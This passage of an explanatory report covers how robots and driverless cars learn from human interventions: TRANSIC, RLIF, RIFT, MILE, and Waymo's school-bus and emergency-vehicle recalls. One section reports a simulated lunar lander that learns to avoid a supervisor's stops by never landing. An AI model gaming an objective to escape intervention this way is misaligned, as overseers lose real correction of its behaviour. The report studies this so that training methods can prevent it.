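| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The fixed rule sent an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had found no new area for 10 seconds. The learned policy sent fewer alerts, and the robot explored more. People also reported a lower workload, although they did not trust the robot significantly more or rate the alerts as more useful. In a separate simulation, Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 situations with and without human help, and the robot explored 7.7 m² more with help. This supports the view that the robot explored more partly because people helped it,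 not just because it recovered on its own.

Most of the participants were novices, and they supervised only one kind of task. More importantly for blind spots, a stuck robot can measure its own lack of progress, but a car driving past an ambulance is still making good progress by that measure. Nothing would prompt a policy trained on progress to send an alert in that case.

### Unfamiliar situations and missing helpers

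Some theoretical work studies agents that must avoid even one irreversible mistake. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent follows its usual algorithm in states close to those where it has already asked for help, and otherwise asks a mentor. If $\mu_t$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$, the probability of avoiding it over $T$ steps is $\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t$. A risk of 1 in 10,000 per step leaves only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe over 10,000 steps. The agent therefore aims to do almost as well as the mentor over the whole period.

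This approach fails under aliasing for the same reason a novelty detector does. A car that has asked about one large white vehicle will classify the next one as familiar and drive on, even if it is an ambulance.

The helper available after deployment may also differ from those the agent trained with. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark in which agents train without any contact with experts. In the test, they face a changed environment and must decide when to yield control to an expert. The experts are simulated, but this set-up is closer to real deployment than one in which the agent trains with the same helper who will later answer its questions.

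Sometimes no capable helper is available, or paying for one is impractical. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can decline to act when an input looks unfamiliar. Under certain conditions, such an agent can learn, without a mentor, where acting is worthwhile. But if every input is far from anything it knows, it has no safe way to learn this. The paper's guarantee also weakens exponentially as the number of input dimensions grows, so it means little for camera images. Declining to act must also be safe. A robot arm can usually stop and wait, but in Flappy Bird the bird falls if the agent does nothing.

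## How verdicts are used to change the policy

An agent that asks for help will keep asking, because its policy stays the same. People's verdicts and corrections can also be used to train a new policy, so that the agent handles the situation by itself next time. This requires the agent to perceive enough to distinguish cases that need different actions.

Suppose a car cannot tell ambulances from other large white vehicles. One in 200 of these vehicles is an ambulance, and a person moves the car two metres to the right beside each ambulance. A network that learns the average correction will move the car one centimetre to the right beside every large white vehicle, while a network that learns only from the moments when the person took over will move it two metres. As in the altered Catcher game, more data will not help, because the car still cannot tell which vehicles are ambulances.

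Corrections can work for a car that has merely learned to ignore ambulances, or for a robot that sees a table leg clearly but misjudges how its arm will move.

### A second network for the corrections

*TRANSIC* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) corrected errors of this repairable kind on a real robot arm. The robot had to perform four steps of assembling a small table: pushing the tabletop into a corner, grasping a leg, inserting it into a hole and screwing it in. For each step, a teacher policy learned in a simulator, where it had access to the exact positions of all objects. A student policy then learned to copy 10,000 of the teacher's successful runs. The student's input was a point cloud, a set of points that depth cameras measure on the surfaces around the robot.

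The student became the base policy on the real arm. At each step, an operator decided whether to intervene, and the robot waited for the answer. This avoids the problem of late reactions, but it would be impossible in traffic. If the operator intervened, they moved the arm with a hand-held controller, and the system recorded the joint positions before and after:

$$a^R = q^{\text{post}} - q^{\text{pre}}$$

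If the base policy leaves a joint at 30 degrees and the operator moves it to 33, the residual $a^R$ is 3 degrees. A second network learns to predict this residual from the robot's observation and the base policy's action. A gate, which is a classifier trained on the same data, decides whether to apply it. The robot then works alone with the combined policy

$$\pi^{\text{deployed}} = \pi^B + g\,\pi^R$$

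where $\pi^B$ is the base policy, $\pi^R$ the residual policy and $g$ the gate's output, 0 or 1.

The operators supplied 1,043 corrections over 227 runs, most of them for grasping and inserting. Jiang and colleagues then tested each method 20 times per task:

| Success rate (%) | Push tabletop | Grasp leg | Insert leg | Screw in leg | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator policy, transferred directly | 10 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
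| Simulator policy with randomised training | 35 | 60 | 15 | 35 | 36 |
| The same, fine-tuned by imitation | 55 | 35 | 15 | 50 | 39 |
| HG-DAgger | 65 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 43 |
| IWR | 65 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 46 |
| Imitation of real demonstrations only | 40 | 25 | 10 | 15 | 23 |
| TRANSIC | 100 | 95 | 45 | 85 | 81 |

HG-DAgger and IWR also learn from interventions, but they retrain the policy itself. HG-DAgger trains only on the person's actions, while IWR keeps the robot's actions and gives the person's extra weight. Both tended to overwrite what the base policy already did well. For grasping, they had lower success rates than the randomised simulator policy had without any human data. TRANSIC leaves the base policy intact, so a small set of corrections cannot overwrite it. Its advantage is large on three tasks but negligible for inserting a leg, where it succeeded nine times and IWR eight.

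The gate learns from the same interventions as the residual network and in effect predicts where the policy is likely to err. Removing it cut the success rate at screwing in a leg from 85 to 55 per cent. The operators intervened at only about a fifth of all steps, so a network trained on every step gets mostly residuals of zero and learns to correct too little. With the gate, the residual network can learn from the corrections alone. When a person decided when to apply the residual, the average success rate was 82 per cent, compared with 81 for the learned gate.

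Jiang and colleagues also deliberately widened the gap between simulator and world, for example by fitting gripper fingers 9 centimetres shorter than the simulated ones or sticking friction tape to the tabletop. Across five such changes, TRANSIC succeeded in 77 per cent of attempts and IWR in 18 per cent. In all five, the robot could still perceive where things were. A point cloud contains shapes and positions but no information about materials, so the same method could not teach the robot to treat a glass jar differently from a plastic one of the same shape.

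### Correcting perception

Sometimes a robot's cameras capture the information it needs, but the network misreads it because real measurements differ from simulated ones. *GeCo-SRT* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) keeps the base policy fixed and corrects its perception. An added module divides the point cloud into small groups of neighbouring points and measures how flat or edge-like each group is. Several small networks specialise in different shapes. The part of the base policy that chooses actions receives their combined output along with the base policy's own reading of the scene.

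The team collected 60 runs with human corrections for each of four tasks on a real arm: picking up a cube, stacking cubes, picking up a banana and inserting a plug. Without corrections, the simulator policies succeeded in 3.1 per cent of attempts on average. A network that used the base policy's reading of the scene and corrected only the actions raised this to 9.2 per cent. The perception module reached 50.0 per cent, and the team's adaptation of TRANSIC reached 38.3 per cent.

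The low figure for correcting actions alone supports the condition that the agent must perceive enough. The network that corrected only actions had the same kind of corrections to learn from, but its input came from an encoder that handled real point clouds badly. TRANSIC's residual network has its own point cloud encoder, which may be why it did so much better. This is indirect evidence about aliasing, since the camera data contained the missing information.

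Yu and colleagues also carry the perception module from one task to the next. Flat surfaces and edges look much the same whether the robot is picking up a cube or stacking it, so the module should need fewer corrections for each new task. When the robot learned the four tasks in sequence, its success rate, measured just after it learned each task, averaged 63.3 per cent. But in later tests it lost 72 per cent of its success at stacking cubes, even though training mixed in data from earlier tasks.

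The order of tasks may matter too. With ten corrected runs, the robot stacked cubes in 40 per cent of attempts if it had first learned to pick them up, in 27 per cent if it started afresh, and in 17 per cent if it had first learned to insert a plug. Each figure comes from 30 attempts, so the differences between 27 per cent and the other two could easily be due to chance. The team adds that the method may not help when simulated dynamics differ from real ones, because it corrects only perception.

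A policy can also be a program, which a coding agent can rewrite. In *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 writes, tests and revises a program that controls a two-armed robot. The agent can ask a person to demonstrate the task by guiding the robot's arms by hand, and it can build a simulation to test a particular idea. For each of eight tasks, a person could reset the scene at most ten times for the agent's trials. The finished programs ran without the coding agent and succeeded in 221 of 240 attempts.

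The team compared several ways for an agent to develop a program that plugs in a charger. When the agent refined the program in simulation before moving it to the robot, the program failed every time. The real sensor's depth images had gaps at close range but the simulated ones did not, so the program relied on measurements that the robot could not make. When the agent worked on the real robot and used simulation only for specific questions, the program succeeded in all 30 attempts. The success rate was also higher when the agent asked for human demonstrations as it needed them (87 per cent) than when it received them all at the start (53 per cent). Each condition had only one development run, so another run might turn out differently.

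### Learning from interventions alone

All these methods use what the person does after taking over. But a person can be right to intervene and still set a poor example, like the safety driver who slams on the brakes. RLIF, the method of Luo and colleagues, therefore learns from the decision to intervene. It gives the action just before an intervention a reward of −1 and every other action 0. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then maximises the total reward, so the agent learns to avoid situations in which people step in. The car would learn to slow down earlier rather than brake hard at the last moment.

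The method assumes that a person is more likely to step in when the agent's action is bad. The theory behind it also assumes that people would not object to their own way of doing the task. Under these assumptions, Luo and colleagues bound how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one:

$$V^* - V^{\text{RLIF}} \le \min\{V^* - V^{\text{ref}},\; V^* - V^{\text{exp}}\} + \frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

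Here $V^*$ is the value of the best policy, $V^{\text{exp}}$ the value of the person's own actions, and $V^{\text{ref}}$ the value of the policy by which the person judges. The person objects when the agent's action is worse than their own by more than the margin $\delta$, and $\epsilon$ measures how often the learned policy differs from the other two. For a method that imitates the person, the bound has $V^* - V^{\text{exp}}$ in place of the minimum.

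Suppose a driver's own driving is 20 points below the best, but the standard they judge by is only 5 points below it. With $\delta = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the last term is 1. The learned policy is then at most 6 points below the best with RLIF, and at most 21 with imitation. These are worst cases, so RLIF won't necessarily do better in a particular task.

In simulation, the difference was largest when the expert acted badly. These are the scores with the weakest expert in each task, on a scale where 100 is the score of a reference expert:

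| Simulated task | Expert's own score | Imitating corrections (HG-DAgger) | RLIF, random interventions | RLIF, interventions based on value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | about 10 | 29 | 28 | 64 |
| Walking on two legs | about 20 | 12 | 19 | 103 |
| Hopping on one leg | about 15 | 25 | 75 | 108 |

For the pen and the two-legged walker, the agent learned little unless the interventions came at the right moments. The hopping robot did fairly well even with random interventions, so part of its improvement came from something else. The system also trained on a small set of earlier data and on the actions the expert took after taking over.

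RLIF learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, using a real robot arm and with a person intervening. After six rounds of practice, which took 20 minutes, it succeeded every time. It also learned to unfold a cloth, and succeeded in 95 per cent of attempts after seven rounds.

### Why avoiding interventions is not enough

An agent can avoid interventions without doing its job. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated lunar lander, which a supervisor stops whenever it descends too fast near the ground. With RLIF's objective, the lander learned to stay away from the ground altogether, so it never landed and the supervisor never had a reason to stop it.

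Their explanation is geometric. Any policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces like a cut gem, though usually in far more than three dimensions. The rate of interventions is a weighted sum of the coordinates,

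$$\mathcal{I}(d) = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\phi(s,a)$$

where $d(s,a)$ is how often the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\phi(s,a)$ is the probability that the supervisor then intervenes.

Because this sum is linear, minimising it is like setting the gem down on a table, with height representing the number of interventions. The gem may rest on a corner, an edge or a whole face, and every policy touching the table has the fewest interventions possible. The gem rests on a single corner, the best policy, if the supervisor stops every departure from the best action, but on a large face if the supervisor stops only one bad action in one state. For the lander, that face contains policies that land softly, policies that hover until time runs out, and every mixture of the two.

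How much this matters depends on how much those policies differ in value. Suppose a soft landing is worth 200 points and hovering is worth 0. The supervisor's interventions then leave a range of 200 points undecided. Pronovost and colleagues use this range to measure how informative interventions are. The smaller it is, the more the agent learns about the task from them. The researchers also prove that no rule for choosing one policy from the face is right for every task, because whichever policy the rule picks, another on the face is better under some reward, so the agent needs other information to choose.

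This does not contradict the bound for RLIF. Luo and colleagues assumed a supervisor who judges every action in every state by its value, so few useless policies would avoid intervention. Many more would avoid it if the supervisor watched only for a few dangerous situations, as many safety drivers do.

### Staying close to the earlier policy

The remedy that Pronovost and colleagues propose, called RIFT, takes the missing information from the policy the agent already had. It maximises

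$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\big]\Big)\right]$$

The first term penalises interventions. The second penalises differences between the new policy $\pi$ and the earlier policy $\pi_0$, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$, which is zero when the two policies assign the same probabilities. The weight $\omega$ sets how strongly training keeps $\pi$ close to $\pi_0$.

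For a single decision, the solution makes the new probability of each action proportional to $\pi_0(a)\,e^{-\phi(a)/\omega}$. Suppose that near the ground the earlier policy descends fast with probability 0.5, descends slowly with probability 0.3 and hovers with probability 0.2, and that the supervisor stops only fast descents. With $\omega = 0.1$, fast descents practically disappear, and the lander descends slowly 60 per cent of the time and hovers 40 per cent, which keeps the earlier policy's preference for landing. RLIF's learning algorithm favours varied behaviour, so in this example it would make slow descent and hovering equally likely. If $\omega$ is too large, the new policy repeats old mistakes. With $\omega = 1$, for example, the lander would still descend fast 27 per cent of the time.

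The method guarantees that the solution never has a higher rate of interventions than the earlier policy, and that its rate is strictly lower unless the earlier policy already had the lowest possible rate. This is because the earlier policy has no penalty for being different from itself, so any other policy can score better only by causing fewer interventions. The guarantee covers only interventions. Success at the task depends on whether the earlier policy contains useful information about it.

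In the tests, the supervisor was a program trained to do the task well, and it could only trigger an emergency stop. In the lander task, RIFT succeeded in 99 per cent of attempts and RLIF in 62 per cent. When the stop came 32 steps late, RIFT still succeeded in 99 per cent and RLIF in 1 per cent. When the supervisor missed 99 per cent of the steps at which it should have intervened, RIFT still succeeded in 95 per cent of attempts. Needless stops did more harm because they cut attempts short, but RIFT still succeeded in 92 per cent of attempts when such stops would interrupt four out of five good landings.

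The comparison is somewhat unfair to RLIF, because the original version also learns from the person's actions after a takeover. The earlier policies also contained much information about landing, because they had learned by imitating an expert. Pronovost and colleagues checked how much this mattered by starting from a policy that had learned only to avoid interventions. It landed in almost half of its attempts, and RIFT did not improve it, as the theory predicts. When the supervisor watched only the lander's horizontal position, some landers trained with RIFT crashed, because the supervisor's stops had never penalised hitting the ground.

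Training took 2.5 million steps, which would require almost 70 hours of supervision at ten steps a second. The team left tests with people for future work.

RIFT can't solve aliasing either, so no value of $\omega$ will make the car pull over for ambulances alone. Suppose the car drives past large white vehicles with probability 0.99 and pulls over with probability 0.01. A supervisor stops it only when the vehicle is an ambulance, which is one time in 200, and never objects to its pulling over. By the formula for a single decision, the car will still drive past 98 per cent of the time if $\omega$ is 0.01. If $\omega$ is 0.001, it will pull over for 60 per cent of all large white vehicles, whether or not they are ambulances.

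### Learning from why people do not step in

RLIF gives every action that passes without an intervention the same reward, 0. Korkmaz and Bıyık's method, MILE, learns more from these actions by training the policy with their formula for when people intervene. Under that formula, a person steps in if their own action would be sufficiently better than what they expect the robot to do, after allowing for the effort of intervening.

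How much can be inferred from silence depends on that effort. Suppose a robot's action is equally likely to be harmless or to fall short by 2 points, and that the person correctly anticipates the action. Silence raises the probability that the action is harmless from 50 to 84 per cent if intervening is easy ($c = 1$), but only to 54 per cent if it is harder ($c = 3$). A method that treats every uncorrected action as approved would treat the two cases the same.

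The formula contains Q-values, which the robot does not know. Korkmaz and Bıyık get around this by assuming that people choose better actions with exponentially higher probability. The difference between two Q-values is then equal to the difference between the logarithms of two probabilities,

$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,a') = \ln \pi_h(a \mid s) - \ln \pi_h(a' \mid s)$$

where $\pi_h$ is the person's policy. One network learns this policy, and another learns what the person expects the robot to do. Training adjusts both until they predict when the person intervened, and adjusts the first to predict what the person did as well. The first network then becomes the robot's new policy.

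On a real arm that had to fit an eight-sided block through a hole, MILE reached a success rate of 80 per cent after 12 supervised runs, while methods that imitate corrections barely improved. In simulation, it matched or beat all the alternatives, including RLIF, which probably had too little data. However, the simulated people in these tests intervened according to MILE's own formula, which gave MILE an advantage. In a fairer test with ten real people, the formula predicted their interventions better than a neural network without it, and better than always predicting that nobody would step in.

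MILE's formula depends only on the current moment, but Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people react when progress has stalled over several steps. MILE also assumes that people have an accurate idea of what the robot will do, which participants could get from three runs they watched beforehand. For each task, the researchers manually set a value for the effort of intervening instead of measuring it.

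### When to change the policy and when to map its errors

Before retraining, engineers can check whether the agent's sensors provide enough information to predict people's objections. They can train a classifier on everything the sensors deliver, then test it on verdicts it has not seen. TRANSIC's gate is a classifier of this kind. If the classifier can separate the cases people object to from the rest, a correction to the policy can too. If the classifier fails, the sensors may lack the necessary information, or there may be too few verdicts to learn from.

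Changing the policy is the better choice when this check succeeds, the errors are common enough to supply corrections, and the existing policy is reasonably good. A robot that fumbles with table legs meets all three conditions. Having someone answer its questions indefinitely would take far more work than providing a few hundred corrections.

A map is the better choice when the agent cannot perceive the difference, provided someone can answer its questions or it has a safe fallback action. A map is also better while errors are too rare to learn from. If one large white vehicle in 200 is an ambulance, collecting 60 corrections takes about 12,000 encounters, but a few objections are enough to make the car cautious.

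Many agents need both, because one policy can have both kinds of error and repair is rarely complete. TRANSIC more than doubled the average success rate, yet its robot still failed to insert the leg in 11 of 20 attempts and would need a way to call for help. When the policy changes, the map must change too. A verdict of "acceptable" applies only to the action the agent took at the time, not to a different action that the new policy takes in the same place. If engineers retrain a car that had passed 598 large white vehicles without an objection, and the new policy treats such vehicles differently, the count of passes without an objection restarts at zero.

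## How the check works for road vehicles

A driverless car's policy changes with every software release, so people have to keep checking it. During testing, a safety driver sits behind the wheel and takes over when the car makes a mistake. Once the cars carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, remote staff, police officers, firefighters, schools and regulators judge the driving.

### Takeovers

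A safety driver who takes over is objecting to something the car is doing, in a situation the car's own driving led to. Companies call any switch out of automated control a disengagement, whether the driver or the software starts it. In the mid-2010s California began requiring companies testing on its roads to report their disengagements, and people soon used the reports to rank companies by miles driven per disengagement.

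Such a ranking is a poor guide to how acceptable the driving was. Suppose that over 100,000 miles a car makes 20 clumsy manoeuvres and two dangerous ones. A cautious safety driver takes control 22 times and a tolerant one twice. A tired driver who tolerates the clumsy manoeuvres and misses one of the dangerous ones takes control once. The policy is the same in each case, but the least attentive driver produces the best record. A company can also lower its count by testing on quiet suburban roads. The count also gives a jerky lane change the same weight as a near-collision with a pedestrian.

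The record of a single takeover is far more useful than the total number of takeovers, because it shows engineers what the sensors registered and what the driver did. They can replay the moment in a simulator to find out what the car would have done without the takeover, though the answer is only as accurate as the simulator.

### Silent comparison with a human driver

A driving system can also run without controlling the car while a person drives, which is often called shadow mode. The software receives the sensor data and computes the path it would take. Each difference between its path and the person's is a possible error. The person's driving provides raw demonstrations, in the sense used earlier. The driver does nothing extra, so a company can collect these demonstrations from a very large number of cars.

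Like other raw demonstrations, silent tests miss problems that would arise only if the software were driving, and mistakes that the person would make too. They also record many harmless differences, and the size of a difference does not reliably show whether it is dangerous. Suppose a large box lies in the road and the driver passes it on the left. A policy that would pass just as safely on the right may be four metres from the driver's path, while a policy that would clip the box may be only half a metre from it. The policy that would clip the box then scores better on the usual measure, which is the average distance between the policy's path and the driver's over the next few seconds.

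### Scoring several paths

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the single recorded path with several that people had scored. It is a benchmark from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, for policies that turn camera images directly into a path. It contains 4,021 clips of 20 seconds each: 2,037 for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing.

All the clips show rare situations. An automatic search of one batch of 6.4 million miles of driving picked out 6,888 miles. Human reviewers kept about 30 per cent of what it found, or 0.03 per cent of the total. One of the 11 categories covers special vehicles, including emergency vehicles that block the road or require the car to pull over.

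Raters first find the earliest moment when the critical event is visible. A model then generates up to 64 possible paths for the next five seconds, and software narrows them to a small, varied set. The raters choose three of these, including at least one that shows good driving. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. Raters may deduct more when several faults occur together. The best path in every clip scored at least 6, which the team treats as the minimum for safe and feasible driving.

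The benchmark compares a policy's path with the three rated paths at 3 and 5 seconds. At each of these times, a rated path with score $s_i$ is worth

$$s_i \times 0.1^{\max\left\{\max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{lng}}}{\tau_{\text{lng}}},\, \frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right) - 1,\; 0\right\}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{lng}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{lat}}$ are the policy's distances from the rated path along and across the direction of travel, and $\tau_{\text{lng}}$ and $\tau_{\text{lat}}$ are the tolerances. The policy receives the highest of the three values at each time. Its score for the clip is the average over the two times, or 4 if the average is lower than that.

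At speeds of 11 metres per second (about 40 km/h) or more, the tolerances are 4 metres lengthwise and 1 metre sideways after 3 seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres after 5 seconds. They shrink at lower speeds, down to half these values. Suppose that after 3 seconds a policy's path is 1.5 metres to one side of a path rated 10, that after 5 seconds it is within tolerance of that path, and that it is far from the other two rated paths at both times. It earns $10 \times 0.1^{0.5} \approx 3.2$ at 3 seconds and 10 at 5 seconds, so its score is the average, 6.6. In the example with the box, a policy could earn full marks on either side if the raters had given 10 points to a path on each side.

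Rater-based scores and distances from the recorded path agreed only mildly across 19 policies submitted by research groups. WayNet had one of the smallest distance errors but a much lower rater-based score than most, while HMVLM had a larger distance error than many but one of the highest rater-based scores. Simulation played little part in the policies that Xu and colleagues describe in detail. Only one of the five whose training data they list used data from the CARLA simulator.

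The scoring rule is better at comparing ordinary competence than at exposing dangerous errors. Because of the floor, a policy that heads somewhere no rater considered gets 4 points, however much harm it would do. One such clip among 100 lowers an average of 8.00 to 7.96. Driving past a stopped school bus is both unsafe and illegal, but the basic deductions leave 6 points, the minimum for acceptable driving, unless the raters choose to deduct more.

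The benchmark also doesn't measure the later consequences of the policy's choices, since it scores only the next five seconds of a recorded scene. A car that would stop for a school bus and set off again ten seconds later could get a full score. Xu and colleagues chose this design because realistic sensor simulation would have required too much computing.

### Verdicts without a safety driver

In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about the remote staff who assist their driverless cars. Markey (2026) reports that these staff give advice or approval when the software meets a dangerous or uncertain situation, and that they generally do not steer the car. Their judgements therefore cover only the situations the software identifies as difficult, and they may never see a mistake it makes in a situation it treats as routine. The companies refused to disclose how often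 staff intervene, so outsiders cannot calculate even the equivalent of a takeover rate.

Police officers, firefighters and school staff judge what the car did, and they catch mistakes that the driving policy made with high confidence. But they report only what goes wrong in front of them. Their complaints prove that an error exists, but estimating how common it is also requires a count of the times the cars behaved well.

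Regulators gather such complaints and can press a company to issue a recall, which for a driverless fleet usually means a software update. A recall is the most serious judgement because the company acknowledges a defect in every car that runs the software. But recalls come late, and an error that has happened only once or twice is unlikely to prompt one.

### Stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped as required but drove on too early. Waymo explains the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The software had long included features to keep the cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August, which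 reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. Some cars waiting for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way and moved off.

Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. After a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus while children were getting off, NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. That month, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. The company validated a fix and installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. In December it filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles and listed 12 police citations and no collisions.

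The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented more incidents, with 19 by 24 November. On that date, Topka (2025), writing for NHTSA in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo whether it would agree to the district's request to stop driving at the start and end of the school day. Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

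The error recurred after the update. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that by late January schools had counted 23 incidents in Austin, some after the update, and nine in Atlanta since May 2025. Bus cameras recorded the Austin violations. The Atlanta count begins before the faulty release, so that release probably does not explain every case. According to EVMagz, Waymo said that the sensors of the car in the Atlanta video could not detect the bus's lights or stop sign. If so, that car had an aliasing problem, which changing its priorities could not have solved.

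One of the later events went wrong in a different way, with a remote assistant giving the car a wrong answer. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

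Five human drivers passed the same bus when they should have stopped. A driving system running in one of their cars without controlling it would have recorded its correct decision to stop as a disagreement with the driver.

In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the fix was adequate. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo finished the update. The total is not public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires someone to record the violation and pursue it.

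Waymo also says its cars do better around school buses than people do. Human drivers in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year, a number the school district says it has reduced. The raw counts don show whether Waymo is right, because people drive far more miles there than its cars do. Waymo says its cars encounter thousands of school buses a week nationwide. If the figure was 2,000 a week in autumn 2025, the 12 citations in about seven weeks are about one per 1,200 encounters. At that rate, it would take about 3,500 observed encounters to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a violation, which helps explain how the error could get through testing.

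This case is better evidence that an update can create an error where the earlier policy was acceptable than that a simulator can leave a blind spot. Waymo's account describes a clash between a new prediction method and an older rule. Neither that account nor the NTSB's mentions simulation, and there is no evidence that a simulator left this blind spot. Waymo has long said it uses simulation on a very large scale, but the public record does not establish how much of the driving policy the cars learned there.

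### Emergency vehicles

In the second case, the verdicts came mainly from emergency workers. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark and Waymo cars stopped and built up at junctions. Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* describes a later public hearing where the city's head of emergency management testified that police had helped clear the cars from at least four junctions. In early 2026, a stationary Waymo car in Austin blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting, and the ambulance had to reverse and take another street.

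A car that cannot determine what to do usually stops. In earlier examples, slowing down or pulling over was the cautious choice when no helper was available. However, stopping in the lane in front of an ambulance is unacceptable.

These verdicts are detailed, because the people who give them know exactly what the car should have done. But those people are busy with an emergency at the time, and reaching the company can be slow. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse* reports that one San Francisco official waited 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline. Officials also told NHTSA that some behaviour that had improved was getting worse again.

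On 8 July 2026 NHTSA (2026) wrote to all developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency services. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to recognise or respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. NHTSA did not say how many incidents there had been or name any company. It rejected the idea that such scenes are rare "edge cases" and told developers to focus on fixing the problem immediately.

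At the San Francisco hearing, Waymo said it had trained 1,000 of the city's emergency workers to deal with its cars, and that they could switch off the driving system and move a stranded car themselves. City officials objected that this left the work to them.

The clearest change to the software came in the autumn. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports a collision in which a car had followed a police officer's directions at a junction until something temporarily hid the officer. Waymo finished an update for such junctions on 6 November and filed a recall on 19 November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives the number of vehicles as 4,488. Waymo had not finished a remedy for a second recall, which concerned cars that entered closed freeway lanes. California had already barred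 Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company suspended freeway driving across the country.

The problem had continued after NHTSA's letter. On 14 September a hotel guest filmed an empty Waymo car in a stand-off with an Austin fire engine, according to AutoSpies' *Austin Waymo Forces Stand Off With Fire Truck*. It is too early to tell whether the November update works, and without a count of emergency encounters, nobody outside the company can tell whether the error rate is falling.

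This case resembles the ambulance example from the introduction, but the resemblance is not evidence of what caused it. NHTSA does not mention simulation in its letter, and it lists failures to recognise a scene together with failures to respond to it. Waymo also knows that emergency vehicles matter, since its benchmark has a category for them.

### Crash rates

The best evidence of how safe the cars are overall is a comparison of crash rates, since takeovers and complaints cannot show this. Waymo publishes its own comparison, which now runs through June 2026. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, presents a separate analysis in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

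| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271 million, up to June 2026 | about 50 million, 2021–2024 |
| Area | five metropolitan areas | four cities |
| Crashes a driver would report to police | – | 68% fewer |
| Crashes with injuries | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Crashes with serious or fatal injuries | 95% fewer | – |

Waymo estimates that its vehicles had 841 fewer injury crashes and 55 fewer serious ones than human drivers would have had. Together with the percentages, this implies about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers, and three serious ones, compared with 58. These differences are too large to be due to chance, and the two analyses agree closely on injuries even though one comes from outside the company.

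The comparison depends on how researchers build the human benchmark. Drivers do not report every minor crash, so Waymo applies a 32 per cent correction to human injury crashes, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. IIHS instead removed trivial events from the companies' reports, judging that a person would normally report only 22 per cent of 736 reported crashes to the police. The human average also includes old cars without automatic braking, so part of the advantage may come from the vehicle rather than the policy.

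Results also vary by city. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, the IIHS found that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4 per cent higher.

Waymo's figures support conclusions about some broad kinds of crash. For example, injury crashes involving pedestrians were 93 per cent less frequent than in the human benchmark. But the figures provide almost no evidence about how the cars behave around school buses or ambulances. The crash rate doesn't count a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, or one that delays an ambulance, even if the patient dies. The comparison also covers only city streets, so it provides no evidence about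 how the cars handle closed freeway lanes.

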